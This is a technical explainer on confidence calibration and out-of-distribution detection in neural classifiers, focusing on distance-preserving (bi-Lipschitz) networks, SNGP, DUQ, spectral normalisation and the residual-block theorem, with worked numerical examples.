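# Lipschitz and distance-preserving transformers for uncertainty estimation, and whether their confidence is calibrated

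## What do calibration, unfamiliar inputs and Lipschitz maps have to do with each other?

A neural-network classifier assigns an input to one of a fixed set of classes and gives that choice a probability, its *confidence*. The classifier may be right less often, or more often, than its confidence implies. It may also give high confidence to an input from a different source than its training data, called an *out-of-distribution* (OOD) input. Since about 2020, several research groups have tried to handle unfamiliar inputs by constraining the network so that inputs far apart stay far apart in its internal features, and letting confidence fall as an input's features get further from those of the training data. The constraint is a *Lipschitz* condition, a limit on how much a function may stretch or shrink distances. Transformers, the architecture of today's language models and many image classifiers,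 are hard to constrain in this way. Satisfying the constraint also does not by itself make the probabilities correct.

### Where the confidence comes from

The last layer of a classifier produces one real number per class, the *logit*. The softmax function turns the logits z₁, …, z_K of K classes into probabilities:

p_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K))

The class with the largest logit is the prediction, and its probability is the confidence. If three classes have logits 2, 1 and 0, the confidence is 0.67. Multiplying the logits by 3 raises it to 0.95, and multiplying them by 10 instead raises it to 0.99995. The predicted class stays the same because the scaling changes only the length of the logit vector.

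Training increases the length of the logit vector. Networks usually learn by minimising the *negative log-likelihood* (NLL, or cross-entropy), the average of minus the logarithm of the probability given to the true label. *Mitigating Neural Network Overconfidence with Logit Normalization* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2022) shows that once the true class of a training example has the largest logit, lengthening the logit vector without changing its direction lowers the loss further, so training keeps lengthening it. In a network trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes of animals and vehicles, the logit vectors had an average length of 12.80 on CIFAR-10 images and 10.91 on photographs of house numbers from another dataset, SVHN. The lengthening had carried over to images that belong to none of the ten classes. In one pair of examples from the paper, the familiar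 image and the OOD image both get a confidence of 1.0.

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) had seen the same process in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, where they also tracked accuracy. Late in the training of a 110-layer image classifier, its test error fell from 29% to 27% while its NLL on test images got worse, so it was classifying more images correctly but its probabilities were becoming less reliable. Their finding that larger networks are more overconfident is now partly out of date. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, trained 420 models on eight tasks and found that classifiers that started from large pretrained models were consistently better calibrated than those trained from scratch. The mechanism of logit growth still applies, but how much it harms calibration varies a good deal between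 models.

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that networks built from linear layers and ReLU units, which replace negative numbers by zero, can be highly confident far from the data. Such a network is piecewise affine, meaning that it divides the input space into finitely many regions and computes a function of the form Vx + a on each. If an input x is scaled to αx with α growing, αx eventually stays in a single region. There, the difference between the logits of classes k and j is α(v_k − v_j)·x plus a constant, where v_k is the k-th row of V, so it grows in proportion to α. Under the mild condition that V has no two identical rows, the confidence therefore tends to 1 in almost every direction, even if the input has become meaningless.

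The theorem assumes that inputs can grow without limit, but pixel values are bounded, so it explains the tendency toward overconfidence better than it predicts any particular mistake on an image. Hein and colleagues also prove the opposite result for radial basis function networks, whose logits are sums of terms that shrink with distance from stored points. Far from the data, these logits all go to zero and each of the K classes gets a probability close to 1/K. Whether a classifier is highly confident far from the data therefore depends on its architecture.

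### Calibration and how to measure it

A classifier is *calibrated* if its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, about 80% of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence should be correct. Strictly, this is top-label calibration, because it concerns only the probability of the predicted class. Like most of the literature, *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) uses this as a simpler and more practical criterion than calibration of the whole probability vector.

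The usual summary is the *expected calibration error* (ECE). It sorts n predictions into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighted by the number of predictions in the bin:

ECE = Σ_m (|B_m| / n) · |acc(B_m) − conf(B_m)|

Suppose a two-class model makes 100 predictions. It makes 60 with a confidence of 0.9 and gets 48 right, so its accuracy on them is 0.8 and the gap is 0.1. It makes the other 40 with a confidence of 0.6 and gets 24 right, so its accuracy is 0.6 and there is no gap. Weighting each gap by its share of the predictions gives an ECE of 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.06, which papers often report as 6%.

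ECE depends on where the bins begin and end, and overconfident and underconfident predictions within one bin cancel out. A worse problem is that a useless model can score perfectly. If 5% of patients have a disease, a model that answers "healthy, 0.95" for every patient is right 95% of the time, which matches its confidence, so its ECE is zero even though it never finds a sick person. *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (Liu, Padhy and colleagues, 2022) does not define good uncertainty by ECE because a model can score perfectly this way, by predicting the label frequencies.

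They instead use *strictly proper scoring rules*, which are loss functions whose expected value is lowest only when the model reports the true probabilities. NLL is one, and so is the *Brier score*, the average squared distance between the vector of predicted probabilities and the vector with a 1 for the true class and 0 elsewhere. (Some authors also divide by the number of classes.) Both reward a model for being calibrated and for telling easy cases from hard ones. Because an improvement in either can lead to a better score, a fall in NLL alone does not prove that calibration improved.

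### Ranking is a different achievement

Detecting OOD inputs only requires that they get higher uncertainty scores than familiar inputs; the scores don't have to be correct probabilities. The standard measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which equals the probability that a random OOD input gets a higher uncertainty score than a random familiar one. If two familiar inputs score 0.1 and 0.4 and two OOD inputs score 0.3 and 0.5, the OOD input has the higher score in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Random scores give an AUROC of 0.5 on average, and perfect separation gives 1.

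The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so applying any strictly increasing function to all of them leaves it unchanged but can raise or lower the ECE. The table illustrates this with the 100 predictions from above. In each row, the model predicts the same classes and gets the same 72 right, and only the reported confidences differ.

| Confidence reported for the 60 / for the 40 | Order of the scores | ECE | NLL | Brier score |
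|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 / 0.60 (original) | – | 0.060 | 0.596 | 0.396 |
| 0.80 / 0.60 | unchanged | 0 | 0.569 | 0.384 |
| 0.54 / 0.51 | unchanged | 0.192 | 0.665 | 0.472 |
| 0.72 / 0.72 | lost | 0 | 0.593 | 0.403 |

The first three rows have identical ranking ability, but their calibration ranges from perfect to badly underconfident. The last row is perfectly calibrated but cannot rank anything. Its NLL is slightly better than the original model's because NLL heavily penalizes the original model's twelve confident mistakes. Its Brier score is slightly worse because the Brier score penalizes those mistakes less.

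In real networks, too, OOD detection can improve while calibration gets worse. Wei and colleagues propose dividing each logit vector by its own length during training, so that making the vector longer no longer reduces the loss. On CIFAR-10, this raised the average AUROC over six OOD datasets from 91.55% to 96.91%, but it also raised the ECE from 3.20% to 66.95%. A network that gets about 95% of its test images right cannot overstate its accuracy by 67 points, so the error must have been extreme underconfidence.

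*Temperature scaling*, the standard repair, removed most of that error. It divides every logit by a single number T, the temperature, which the developer chooses to minimise NLL on labelled data held back from training. A T above 1 lowers confidence, a T below 1 raises it, and the predicted class never changes. Temperature scaling reduced the ECE of Wei and colleagues' network to 0.41%, compared with 0.66% for the ordinary network after the same treatment. According to *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021), general differences in confidence between models can hide other trends, and temperature scaling removes those differences. A claim that one architecture is better calibrated than another is therefore much stronger if it still holds after both have been temperature-scaled. A fixed T cannot repair confidence far from the data, because in the theorem of Hein and colleagues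 it only slows the growth of the logits by a constant factor, and confidence still approaches 1.

Calibration and OOD detection are also separate questions in principle. A photograph of a house number belongs to none of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, so every answer the classifier can give is wrong, and its confidence has no useful accuracy rate to match. Researchers therefore measure calibration on inputs that have a correct label, either familiar ones or altered versions of them, and measure detection on inputs that may not have one. The two measurements also concern partly different kinds of uncertainty. A handwritten 3 that looks like an 8 deserves a confidence near one half however much data the model has seen, because the uncertainty comes from noise in the task. OOD detection tries to pick up *epistemic* uncertainty, which comes from a lack of data or knowledge.

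Two other baselines recur in the experiments, and both need several network runs for each input. *Monte Carlo dropout* randomly switches off some of the network's units at test time, as is common in training. It averages the predictions over several passes and uses their spread as a measure of uncertainty. A *deep ensemble* averages the predictions of several networks, often five, trained independently from different random starting points. The compute needed to train and run it grows in proportion to the number of networks.

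Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, call deep ensembles the de facto gold standard, but caution that much of their lead over single networks disappears once those networks are properly calibrated. The geometric methods aim for similar quality from one pass of one network. Such methods are called *deterministic uncertainty methods*, and the best known one relevant here is SNGP, which combines a distance constraint with an output layer that responds to distance.

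### Lipschitz maps and feature collapse

All layers before the last one together form a function h, which turns an input x into a vector of features h(x). The *Lipschitz constant* of h is the most it can stretch the distance between two inputs: the smallest L for which ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖ ≤ L‖x − x′‖ holds for every pair. The function is *bi-Lipschitz*, or distance-preserving, if there is a positive lower bound as well:

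L₁‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖ ≤ L₂‖x − x′‖, with 0 < L₁ ≤ L₂

A bi-Lipschitz map can change the distances between inputs, but only within fixed factors. Such a map is injective, meaning that two different inputs never get the same features (*A provable control of sensitivity of neural networks through a direct parameterization*, 2024).

Ordinary training provides no lower bound. In *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network*, van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2020) give an example with two input numbers, x₁ and x₂, both of which normally lie within a few units of zero. The label depends only on the sign of x₁. The familiar input (1, 0) and the very unusual input (1, 1000) are 1000 apart. A network can solve the task by learning h(x₁, x₂) = x₁, which maps both inputs to the feature 1. No output layer can then treat them differently, since it receives the same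 number for both. This mapping of clearly different inputs to nearly the same features is called *feature collapse*. By contrast, h(x₁, x₂) = (x₁, 0.1·x₂) is bi-Lipschitz with L₁ = 0.1 and L₂ = 1. It maps the two inputs to (1, 0) and (1, 100), so an output layer that uses distance can detect that the second is far from everything in the training set.

The collapsing map in this example has a Lipschitz constant of 1, so an upper bound alone does not prevent collapse. Even a constant function satisfies every upper bound. Tightening the bound can even do harm, because a small Lipschitz constant crowds features together, as *Latent Discriminant deterministic Uncertainty* (2022) explains. A method with "Lipschitz" in its name therefore may not preserve distances. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021) describes the lower bound as providing *sensitivity*, which means that a change in the input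 shows up in the features. The upper bound provides *smoothness*, which means that a small change in the input does not have a huge effect on the features, since that would hurt performance on new data.

Accuracy does not reveal feature collapse. *Latent Discriminant deterministic Uncertainty* compares two networks on a toy task with two crescent-shaped classes. Both reach about 99% accuracy, although one has collapsed features. On a larger scale, *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues, 2021) tests whether a distance-based output layer on top of learned features can tell CIFAR-10 images from house numbers. Without a bi-Lipschitz constraint, one version classified 93.6% of CIFAR-10 images correctly but did no better than chance at telling the two datasets apart (AUROC 0.498). With the constraint, the AUROC was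 0.959. But the two networks also differed in architecture, so the difference cannot be attributed to the constraint alone, and a second method reached 0.876 on the same unconstrained architecture.

Even before any experiment, there are two reasons to doubt the idea. First, collapse is often the right behaviour for a classifier. Van Amersfoort and colleagues observe in the 2020 paper that if x₂ is a medical reading, a value of 1000 should raise an alarm, but if it is the temperature on some distant planet, ignoring it is correct. The network cannot learn from the training data which case applies, and having to represent irrelevant changes may make accurate classification harder. Second, a bi-Lipschitz condition is relative to a chosen distance between inputs, and *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (2021) warns that a suitable distance is hard to choose for high-dimensional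 data. For example, a photograph shifted by a few pixels may be further from the original, measured pixel by pixel, than a picture of something else is.

The condition also doesn't contain any probabilities. In the example above, the strange input ends up about 100 away from the familiar ones, and the output layer still has to turn that distance into a confidence. It could assign 0.5 or 0.8 and rank the inputs equally well, as long as familiar inputs get higher confidence, but at most one of those values is correct. Distance preservation directly affects whether unfamiliar inputs can stand out, but it affects calibration only through the output layer and the data the developer uses to set that layer's scale.

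### The transformer block

A transformer represents its input as a list of vectors, one for each *token* (a piece of text or a patch of an image). It passes the list through a stack of blocks of the same design, each with two main parts.

The first part is *attention*, which moves information between tokens. Three learned matrices turn each token's vector into a query q, a key k and a value v. The score qᵢ·kⱼ/√d, where d is the dimension of q and k, sets how strongly token i draws on token j. A softmax turns the scores for token i into weights that add up to 1, and the output for token i is the weighted average of all the values. Query and key both depend linearly on the input, so the scores grow with the square of its size. The Lipschitz Regularized Transformer (LRFormer) replaces this dot product with a score based on distance. The second part of the block is a small two-layer *feed-forward*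 network that acts on each token's vector separately.

Around both parts sit two devices that matter for distances. A *residual connection* adds a part's input to its output, giving x + F(x) instead of F(x), so that x itself is carried along. *Layer normalisation* (LN) takes a token's vector, subtracts the mean of its entries, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift. In the most common arrangement the block computes

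y = x + Attention(LN(x)), then z = y + FeedForward(LN(y)),

although some models, among them the widely used language model BERT, normalise after the addition instead. At the top of the stack a linear layer reads the vector of one special token, or an average over the tokens, and produces the logits.

Layer normalisation discards the size of a vector. Before the learned scale and shift, it turns (1, 2, 3) and (100, 200, 300) into the same vector, about (−1.22, 0, 1.22), so on its own it is a small case of feature collapse. The argument of Hein and colleagues also does not apply to networks with layer normalisation, because it relies on logits that keep growing as the input moves outwards and on layers that are piecewise affine. Neither attention nor layer normalisation is piecewise affine. *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (2025) proves that, in the idealised case of infinitely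 wide networks trained to convergence, including layer normalisation keeps the output bounded even infinitely far from the training data. Bounded outputs can still give high confidence, since a difference of 10 between the logits of a two-class model already gives a confidence of 0.99995.

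## Why should uncertainty grow with distance from the training data?

A classifier outputs probabilities even for inputs about which its training data contain no information. The case for distance-preserving networks starts with the question of what those probabilities should be. *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2020), which introduced SNGP, derives an answer from decision theory. The 2022 journal version repeats the derivation with small changes.

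### A game against nature

One example is a chatbot that answers questions about the weather. It sorts each message into one of K intents, such as a request for tomorrow's forecast. All its training messages concern the weather, so they come from a limited region of the input space, the *in-domain* region. Users can type anything, and the chatbot still has to assign probabilities to the K intents. More weather questions would not help it with other messages, because they carry no information about those messages' labels.

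Liu and colleagues score a prediction p with a strictly proper scoring rule, such as NLL or the Brier score. If the developer knew the true label probabilities p* everywhere, reporting them would give the lowest expected loss. Since nobody knows p* outside the domain, they look for the prediction with the smallest worst-case loss:

min over p of [ max over p* of E_x s(p, p* | x) ]

Here s(p, p* | x) is the expected loss at input x. p* has to agree with the training data inside the domain but can be anything outside it. This is a game in which the model outputs p, and p* is then whichever allowed choice makes the loss as large as possible.

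The proof splits the expected loss into an in-domain part and an out-of-domain part, each weighted by the share of inputs that fall in that region. Because the regions do not overlap, the label probabilities in one do not restrict those in the other. Inside the domain, the proof takes the learned prediction as given, which fixes the loss there. Outside, the worst-case label probabilities can be chosen separately at each input. This reduces the problem to choosing a prediction at a single input about which the model has no information.

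The uniform prediction, 1/K for every class, minimizes the worst-case loss. Under NLL, the loss is largest when the true label is the class with the lowest predicted probability. Any non-uniform prediction gives some class less than 1/K and so risks a loss above log K, while the uniform prediction's loss is log K whichever label is true. With ten classes, a model that puts 0.95 on one class and splits the rest evenly among the other nine can lose 5.19, compared with 2.30 for the uniform prediction. The corresponding worst-case Brier scores are 1.89 and 0.90.

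This step follows from a more general theorem. *Game theory, maximum entropy, minimum discrepancy and robust Bayesian decision theory* (Grünwald and Dawid, 2004) shows that if the set of distributions that could be true is closed and convex, the prediction with the smallest worst-case NLL is the distribution in that set with the highest entropy. When any distribution could be true, that is the uniform distribution. The paper extends the result to other losses by defining entropy to match each loss. ECE could not play the same role, because it is not strictly proper and the game could then have infinitely many solutions.

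Liu and colleagues write the solution for the whole input space as a mixture:

p(y | x) = p(y | x, in-domain) · P(in-domain) + (1/K) · P(out-of-domain)

Suppose a ten-class model gives its top class a probability of 0.95, and the input has a 0.3 probability of being in-domain. The confidence should then be 0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.355, where 0.1 is the uniform probability over ten classes. It would be 0.95 for an input certain to be in-domain and 0.1 for one certain to be out-of-domain.

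This calculation treats P(in-domain) as a probability for a single input, as Liu and colleagues later do. The proof covers only a narrower case, in which every input lies wholly inside or wholly outside the domain and P(in-domain) is the share of all inputs that lie inside. The optimal prediction in that case jumps from 0.95 to 0.1 at the edge of the domain and is never 0.355.

If the developer is unsure about a single input, the theorem of Grünwald and Dawid gives a slightly different confidence from the mixture formula. The true probability of the top class is then at least 0.3 × 0.95 = 0.285, and the remaining 0.7 can be distributed among the classes in any way. Entropy is highest when none of the 0.7 goes to the top class and the other nine classes end up equal, at about 0.079 each. The confidence that minimizes the worst-case NLL is therefore 0.285. Its worst-case NLL is 2.169, compared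 with 2.180 for the mixture. The difference is small, and both answers depend on the in-domain probability of 0.3. But the mixture formula interpolates between two proven cases and is not optimal for an uncertain input.

### What the worst case assumes

The argument for a uniform prediction assumes the worst case. In a footnote to the 2022 version, Liu and colleagues concede that this is conservative and that it assumes the classes all differ in meaning. Their example is a cancer model, where the worst case is a different type of cancer that needs a completely different treatment. They contrast this with a CIFAR-10 classifier that receives a photograph of a pickup truck. A non-uniform prediction is sensible there because CIFAR-10 has a "truck" class, though not one for pickup trucks.

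Predicting all classes equally increases the average loss when one label is usually right. Suppose "truck" is an acceptable label for 90% of the pickup photographs. A model that gives "truck" 0.9 and spreads the rest evenly has an average NLL of 0.54, while the uniform prediction always has an NLL of 2.30. The uniform prediction is also badly calibrated here, because a model that favours "truck" only slightly, with a confidence just above 0.1, would be right 90% of the time. Minimising the worst-case loss and matching the actual frequency of correct answers are different goals, and they conflict whenever the labels are more predictable than in the worst case. Grünwald and Dawid decline to recommend the worst-case approach, and remark that all minimax methods have problems.

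The argument also does not address calibration inside the domain. If a classifier is 95% confident on familiar inputs but right only 85% of the time, the formula does not change the 95% wherever the in-domain probability is 1. Liu and colleagues infer from the mixture that distance awareness is important for calibration as well as for OOD detection, and note that NLL and the Brier score are upper bounds on calibration error. However, the proof holds the in-domain loss fixed and minimises a hypothetical worst-case loss outside the domain, so neither part shows that the resulting probabilities will match observed frequencies.

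### From the in-domain probability to distance

Liu and colleagues say in an appendix that the theorem is meant to show that good uncertainty estimation needs the in-domain probability, not to serve as a practical algorithm. They reason that if this probability were unnecessary, the unique optimal prediction would not contain it. They then argue informally that estimating it requires a good notion of the distance between an input and the training data. They call distance awareness a necessary condition for optimal uncertainty, but the proof establishes at most that the in-domain probability is necessary, and distance is only one way to estimate it.

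Bayes' rule shows what is missing. If a share π of inputs comes from the training distribution, with density f_in, and the others come from some other distribution with density f_out, then

P(in-domain | x) = π f_in(x) / (π f_in(x) + (1 − π) f_out(x))

If π = 0.5 and f_in is 0.01 at some input, the in-domain probability there is 0.5 when f_out is also 0.01, and 0.99 when f_out is 0.0001. The input and the training data are the same in both cases, so every distance between them is the same too. Only the distribution of unfamiliar inputs differs, and the training data do not reveal it.

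*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) raises a related objection to detectors that measure distance between features. These detectors test whether an input's features are far from those seen in training, not whether the input came from another distribution. The answers can differ because the features may not separate familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones, and because the best distance measure depends on OOD data that the developer does not have. Distance is still a reasonable guess when nothing is known about f_out, but Liu and colleagues note that earlier work trained classifiers towards the same mixture by other methods, using generative models or adversarial training.

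### The definition and its empty centre

Liu and colleagues call a model *distance aware* if some summary u(x) of its predictive distribution, for example its entropy or variance, satisfies

u(x) = v(d(x)), with d(x) = E_x′ d_X(x, x′)

where v is a monotonic function, x′ is a random training input and d_X is a "suitable" distance between inputs. Since v can be any monotonic function, the definition constrains only the order of the uncertainty scores and leaves calibration open.

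The summary u can also differ from the confidence the model outputs. This is useful because confidence should reflect noise in the task too, and that noise can be high even in the middle of the training data. In the 2022 version, Liu and colleagues accept that distance from the decision boundary is the better measure for inputs that are familiar but ambiguous. They recommend distance from the training data to guard against the worst case when the inputs may shift. SNGP's prediction combines the two distances.

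A more serious flaw is that d(x) averages over all the training data. Suppose the training inputs lie evenly on a circle of radius 1, with nothing inside. The mean distance to these inputs is 1 from the centre and 4/π, or about 1.27, from any point on the circle. So d(x) is smaller at the empty centre than at the training inputs themselves.

The 2020 version uses the mean *squared* distance, which makes the problem worse. The centre now scores 1 and a training point scores 2. For ordinary Euclidean distance, the mean squared distance from x to the training inputs equals the squared distance from x to their average, plus a constant. The 2020 definition therefore measures only how far an input is from the average of the data. If a training set has two separate clusters of equal size, the most "familiar" input is halfway between them, where there may be no data.

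Later work uses local distances. *Draining Fictitious Knots* (2026) measures the distance to the nearest training point, either in a straight line or along the surface on which the data lie. With the straight-line version, a training point on the circle scores 0 and the centre scores 1, as it should. *A Conformal Prediction Framework for Uncertainty Quantification in Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2025) averages the distances to the K nearest training points, measured either in the input space or in the features of the network's last hidden layer. Averaging reduces the influence of any one stray training example.

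Liu and colleagues' own standard example is local as well. A *Gaussian process* (GP) treats the function it has to learn as random, and gives each input a mean and a variance. A *kernel* sets how strongly the function's values at two inputs are correlated. With the radial basis function kernel, exp(−‖x − x′‖² / 2ℓ²), the correlation dies away once two inputs are more than a few *length scales* ℓ apart. After training, the variance at x is

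u(x) = 1 − kᵀVk

where k lists the kernel values between x and each training input, and V is a matrix that the training data determine. Far from all the data, every entry of k is close to 0 and the variance approaches 1, its value before training. A training point on the far side of the circle contributes almost nothing, whereas in the mean distance it counts as much as any other.

The GP's variance at the empty centre of the circle depends on ℓ. For a GP that predicts a number, with dense and nearly noise-free training data on the circle, the variance on the circle is close to 0. At the centre it is 0.91 if ℓ is 0.5, 0.21 if ℓ is 1, and only 0.015 if ℓ is 2, which is almost as low as if there were data there. The GP with ℓ = 0.5 also fails Liu and colleagues' definition, although they present GPs with this kernel as a classic case that satisfies it. Its variance is high at the centre, close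 to 0 on the circle and high again far outside, while the mean distance to the training data increases steadily from the centre outward. The variance therefore can't be a monotonic function v of the mean distance. The GP's behaviour is sensible, and the definition is better read as referring to distance from nearby data.

### Two conditions for a deep network

A GP applied directly to raw images tends to generalise poorly, so Liu and colleagues apply it to a network's features. They write the classifier as g(h(x)), where h computes the features and g is the output layer. They require g to be distance aware in the feature space, as a GP can be, and h to be distance-preserving, meaning bi-Lipschitz with respect to d_X.

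A toy task with two crescent-shaped classes illustrates the need for both constrained hidden layers and a Gaussian process (GP) output layer. Constraining only the hidden layers, by spectral normalisation of their weights, leaves the network confident far from the data, because an ordinary output layer's confidence depends on distance from the decision boundary. A GP output layer on unconstrained features also stays confident in some regions away from the data, because the hidden layers map inputs there to nearly the same features as training examples. With both changes, confidence is low away from the training data.

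Even together, the conditions do not fully guarantee distance awareness. If h has constants L₁ and L₂, an input at distance d from its nearest training point is between L₁d and L₂d from the nearest training features. For example, if L₁ = 0.5 and L₂ = 2, an input at distance 1 can be up to 2 away from the training features, while an input at distance 2 can be as close as 1, so the farther input can have the closer features. The order is guaranteed only when one input is more than L₂/L₁ = 4 times as far away as the other. Uncertainty therefore rises reliably with input distance only when the distances differ by a large factor, unless L₁ and L₂ are close.

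### Which distance between inputs?

All of this assumes that the distance d_X reflects differences in meaning, and the distances that are easy to compute do not. For a 28 × 28 greyscale image of a handwritten 3, with pixel values between 0 and 1, changing every pixel by 0.15 leaves the digit readable but moves the image by a Euclidean distance of 0.15 × 28 = 4.2. Filling in 16 black pixels to close the gaps, which could turn the 3 into an 8, moves it by only 4.

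Text has the same problem. Adding the word "not" can reverse the meaning of a sentence, while a paraphrase may change most of its words. Suppose a negation is one token edit away from the original sentence, a paraphrase is eight edits away, and the feature map preserves edit distance with L₁ = 0.5 and L₂ = 2. The negation then ends up at most 2 away from the original and the paraphrase at least 4, so the constraint forces the paraphrase to be further away even though it has the same meaning as the original.

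In 2020, Liu and colleagues argued that a bi-Lipschitz condition usually leads a network to preserve meaningful distances anyway, because the upper bound keeps meaningless input changes from altering the features too much, and the lower bound keeps meaningful ones from altering them too little. But the inequality applies the same two constants to both kinds of change. The 2022 version discusses the gap between surface distance and meaning at length, and includes a proposition that preserving surface distance still preserves "semantic" distance, with looser constants. Those constants depend on how much the two distances differ for each pair of inputs, so the proposition doesn't rule out the reversal in the text example.

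In an appendix to the 2022 version, Liu and colleagues sketch what a semantic distance could look like. They describe each input by a long list of attributes, such as the objects in a picture, their colours and the camera angle, and add up the differences using weights chosen by a domain expert. These weights determine which inputs count as unfamiliar. For example, a known object photographed from above is close to the training data if camera angle has almost no weight, and far away if the weight is large. Constraining a network in pixel space does not supply these weights. Liu and colleagues suggest data augmentation and pretraining as ways to help the network learn some of what the expert knows about which changes matter. Spectral normalisation requires no such knowledge, but they acknowledge that its guarantee is looser because it bounds changes in every direction alike.

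## How can a network be made to preserve distances?

The usual method relies on the residual connections that most modern image classifiers and transformers already have. A residual block computes f(x) = x + g(x), where the *branch* g contains the learned layers and the *skip connection* carries x unchanged. If the output of g always changes by less than its input does, g cannot cancel the change in x.

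### The residual-block theorem

Suppose g has a Lipschitz constant of at most α, with α below 1. For two inputs x and x′, the outputs differ by

f(x) − f(x′) = (x − x′) + (g(x) − g(x′))

The second term has a length of at most α‖x − x′‖. By the triangle inequality, adding it can shorten or lengthen x − x′ by no more than that amount:

(1 − α)‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ (1 + α)‖x − x′‖

Each block in a stack takes the previous block's output as its input, so the factors multiply. A stack of n blocks therefore multiplies distances by at least (1 − α)ⁿ and at most (1 + α)ⁿ. Liu and colleagues justify SNGP with this theorem, which they take from earlier work on residual networks. Their version also allows α = 1, but then the lower bound is 0, and a block with g(x) = −x maps every input to the same point.

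For 12 blocks, the guarantee is very loose unless α is small:

| α | Smallest possible factor | Largest possible factor | Largest divided by smallest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.28 | 3.1 | 11 |
| 0.5 | 0.00024 | 130 | 530,000 |
| 0.9 | 10⁻¹² | 2,200 | 2 × 10¹⁵ |

The last column shows how many times further from the training data one input must be than another to guarantee that its features are also further away. With α = 0.5, the theorem rules out an exact collapse but still allows a near-collapse that would be equivalent in practice for any output layer.

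These are worst cases. A network reaches the smallest factor only if every block shrinks the same difference as much as its constant allows, as happens when g(x) = −αx in every block. A trained network may stay far from this, but the theorem doesn't rule out the worst case. The theorem also applies to transformers if their residual branches, which contain attention and layer normalisation, have small enough Lipschitz constants. A transformer block has two residual connections, so 12 transformer blocks count as 24 blocks in the theorem.

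The lower bound comes entirely from the skip connection. For example, the branch g(x₁, x₂) = (0.5x₁, 0) has a Lipschitz constant of 0.5. Without a skip connection, it maps the familiar input (1, 0) and the unfamiliar input (1, 1000) to the same point, (0.5, 0). With one, the outputs are (1.5, 0) and (1.5, 1000), as far apart as the inputs.

### Spectral normalisation

To apply the theorem, a developer has to limit the Lipschitz constant of each branch. For a linear layer Wx + b, this constant is the largest singular value of W, also called its spectral norm. A ReLU has a constant of 1. The product of the layers' constants is an upper bound on the branch's constant, as Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026) show in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*. For example, a branch made of two linear layers, each with a spectral norm of 0.9, and a ReLU between them has a constant of at most 0.81.

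*Spectral normalisation* keeps the spectral norm of each weight matrix at or below a chosen bound c. At every training step it does the following:

1. Estimate the spectral norm by *power iteration*. Take a vector v of length 1, multiply it by W and then by the transpose Wᵀ, and rescale the result to length 1. Each round turns v towards the direction that W stretches most, and the length of Wv is the estimate.
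2. Compare the estimate with c.
3. If the estimate is larger, multiply every entry of W by c divided by the estimate. Otherwise, leave W as it is.

For example, let W have the rows (3, 0) and (4, 5), let c be 0.9, and start from v = (1, 0). Then Wv = (3, 4), so the first estimate is 5. Multiplying (3, 4) by Wᵀ gives (25, 20), which becomes (0.78, 0.62) after rescaling to length 1. W stretches this vector to a length of 6.67, and one more round gives 6.708, which matches the true value, √45, to three decimal places. Since 6.708 is above c, the last step multiplies W by 0.9/6.708 = 0.134, which gives the rows (0.40, 0) and (0.54, 0.67).

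The rescaling also reduces the other singular value of W from 2.24 to 0.30. In a plain layer, this would bring some inputs closer to collapse. In a residual block without a ReLU, x + Wx now stretches every difference by a factor between 1.26 and 1.86, well inside the 0.1 to 1.9 that the theorem allows. If every entry of W had the opposite sign, W would have the same singular values, and therefore the same spectral norm, but the block would shrink every difference to between 0.24 and 0.84 of its original size.

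Power iteration never overestimates the norm, so stopping too early can break the bound. If it had stopped at the first estimate of 5, the rescaled matrix would have had a spectral norm of 1.21, and the theorem would not apply. Implementations usually keep v from one training step to the next, and because the weights change slowly, one round per step is then often enough. Convolutions are harder, because each one corresponds to a very large matrix. *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* describes exact computation of their singular values as requiring a prohibitive amount of compute and cites evidence that popular approximations work less well than they could.

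Other layers can also undo the bound. Many image classifiers use *batch normalisation*, which divides each feature by its standard deviation over the training data and multiplies it by a learned weight. If the standard deviation is 0.1 and the weight is 1, this stretches differences tenfold, so a convolution with a bound of 0.9 followed by batch normalisation can stretch them ninefold. SNGP applies spectral normalisation only to the convolutions. Van Amersfoort and colleagues (2021) also apply it to batch normalisation by scaling down the learned weights.

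### The gradient penalty

A year earlier, van Amersfoort and colleagues had used a different method in *deterministic uncertainty quantification* (DUQ). DUQ learns a central point in feature space for each class, and gives an input one score K_c per class, between 0 and 1, which falls with distance from that class's central point. The highest score determines the prediction and measures how certain it is. DUQ leaves the weights unconstrained and adds a penalty to the training loss:

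λ · ( ‖∇ₓ Σ_c K_c‖² − 1 )²

The gradient ∇ₓ measures how quickly the sum of the scores changes with the input, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. The penalty is *two-sided*: it is zero when the squared length of the gradient is exactly 1, and it grows when the scores become either too sensitive to the input or not sensitive enough. A one-sided version, λ · max(0, ‖∇ₓ Σ_c K_c‖² − 1), penalises only excessive sensitivity, so a constant function incurs no penalty. On the toy task with two crescent-shaped classes, van Amersfoort and colleagues found that the one-sided version left regions of high confidence away from the data, as training without a penalty did. With the two-sided version, the model was certain only near the training data.

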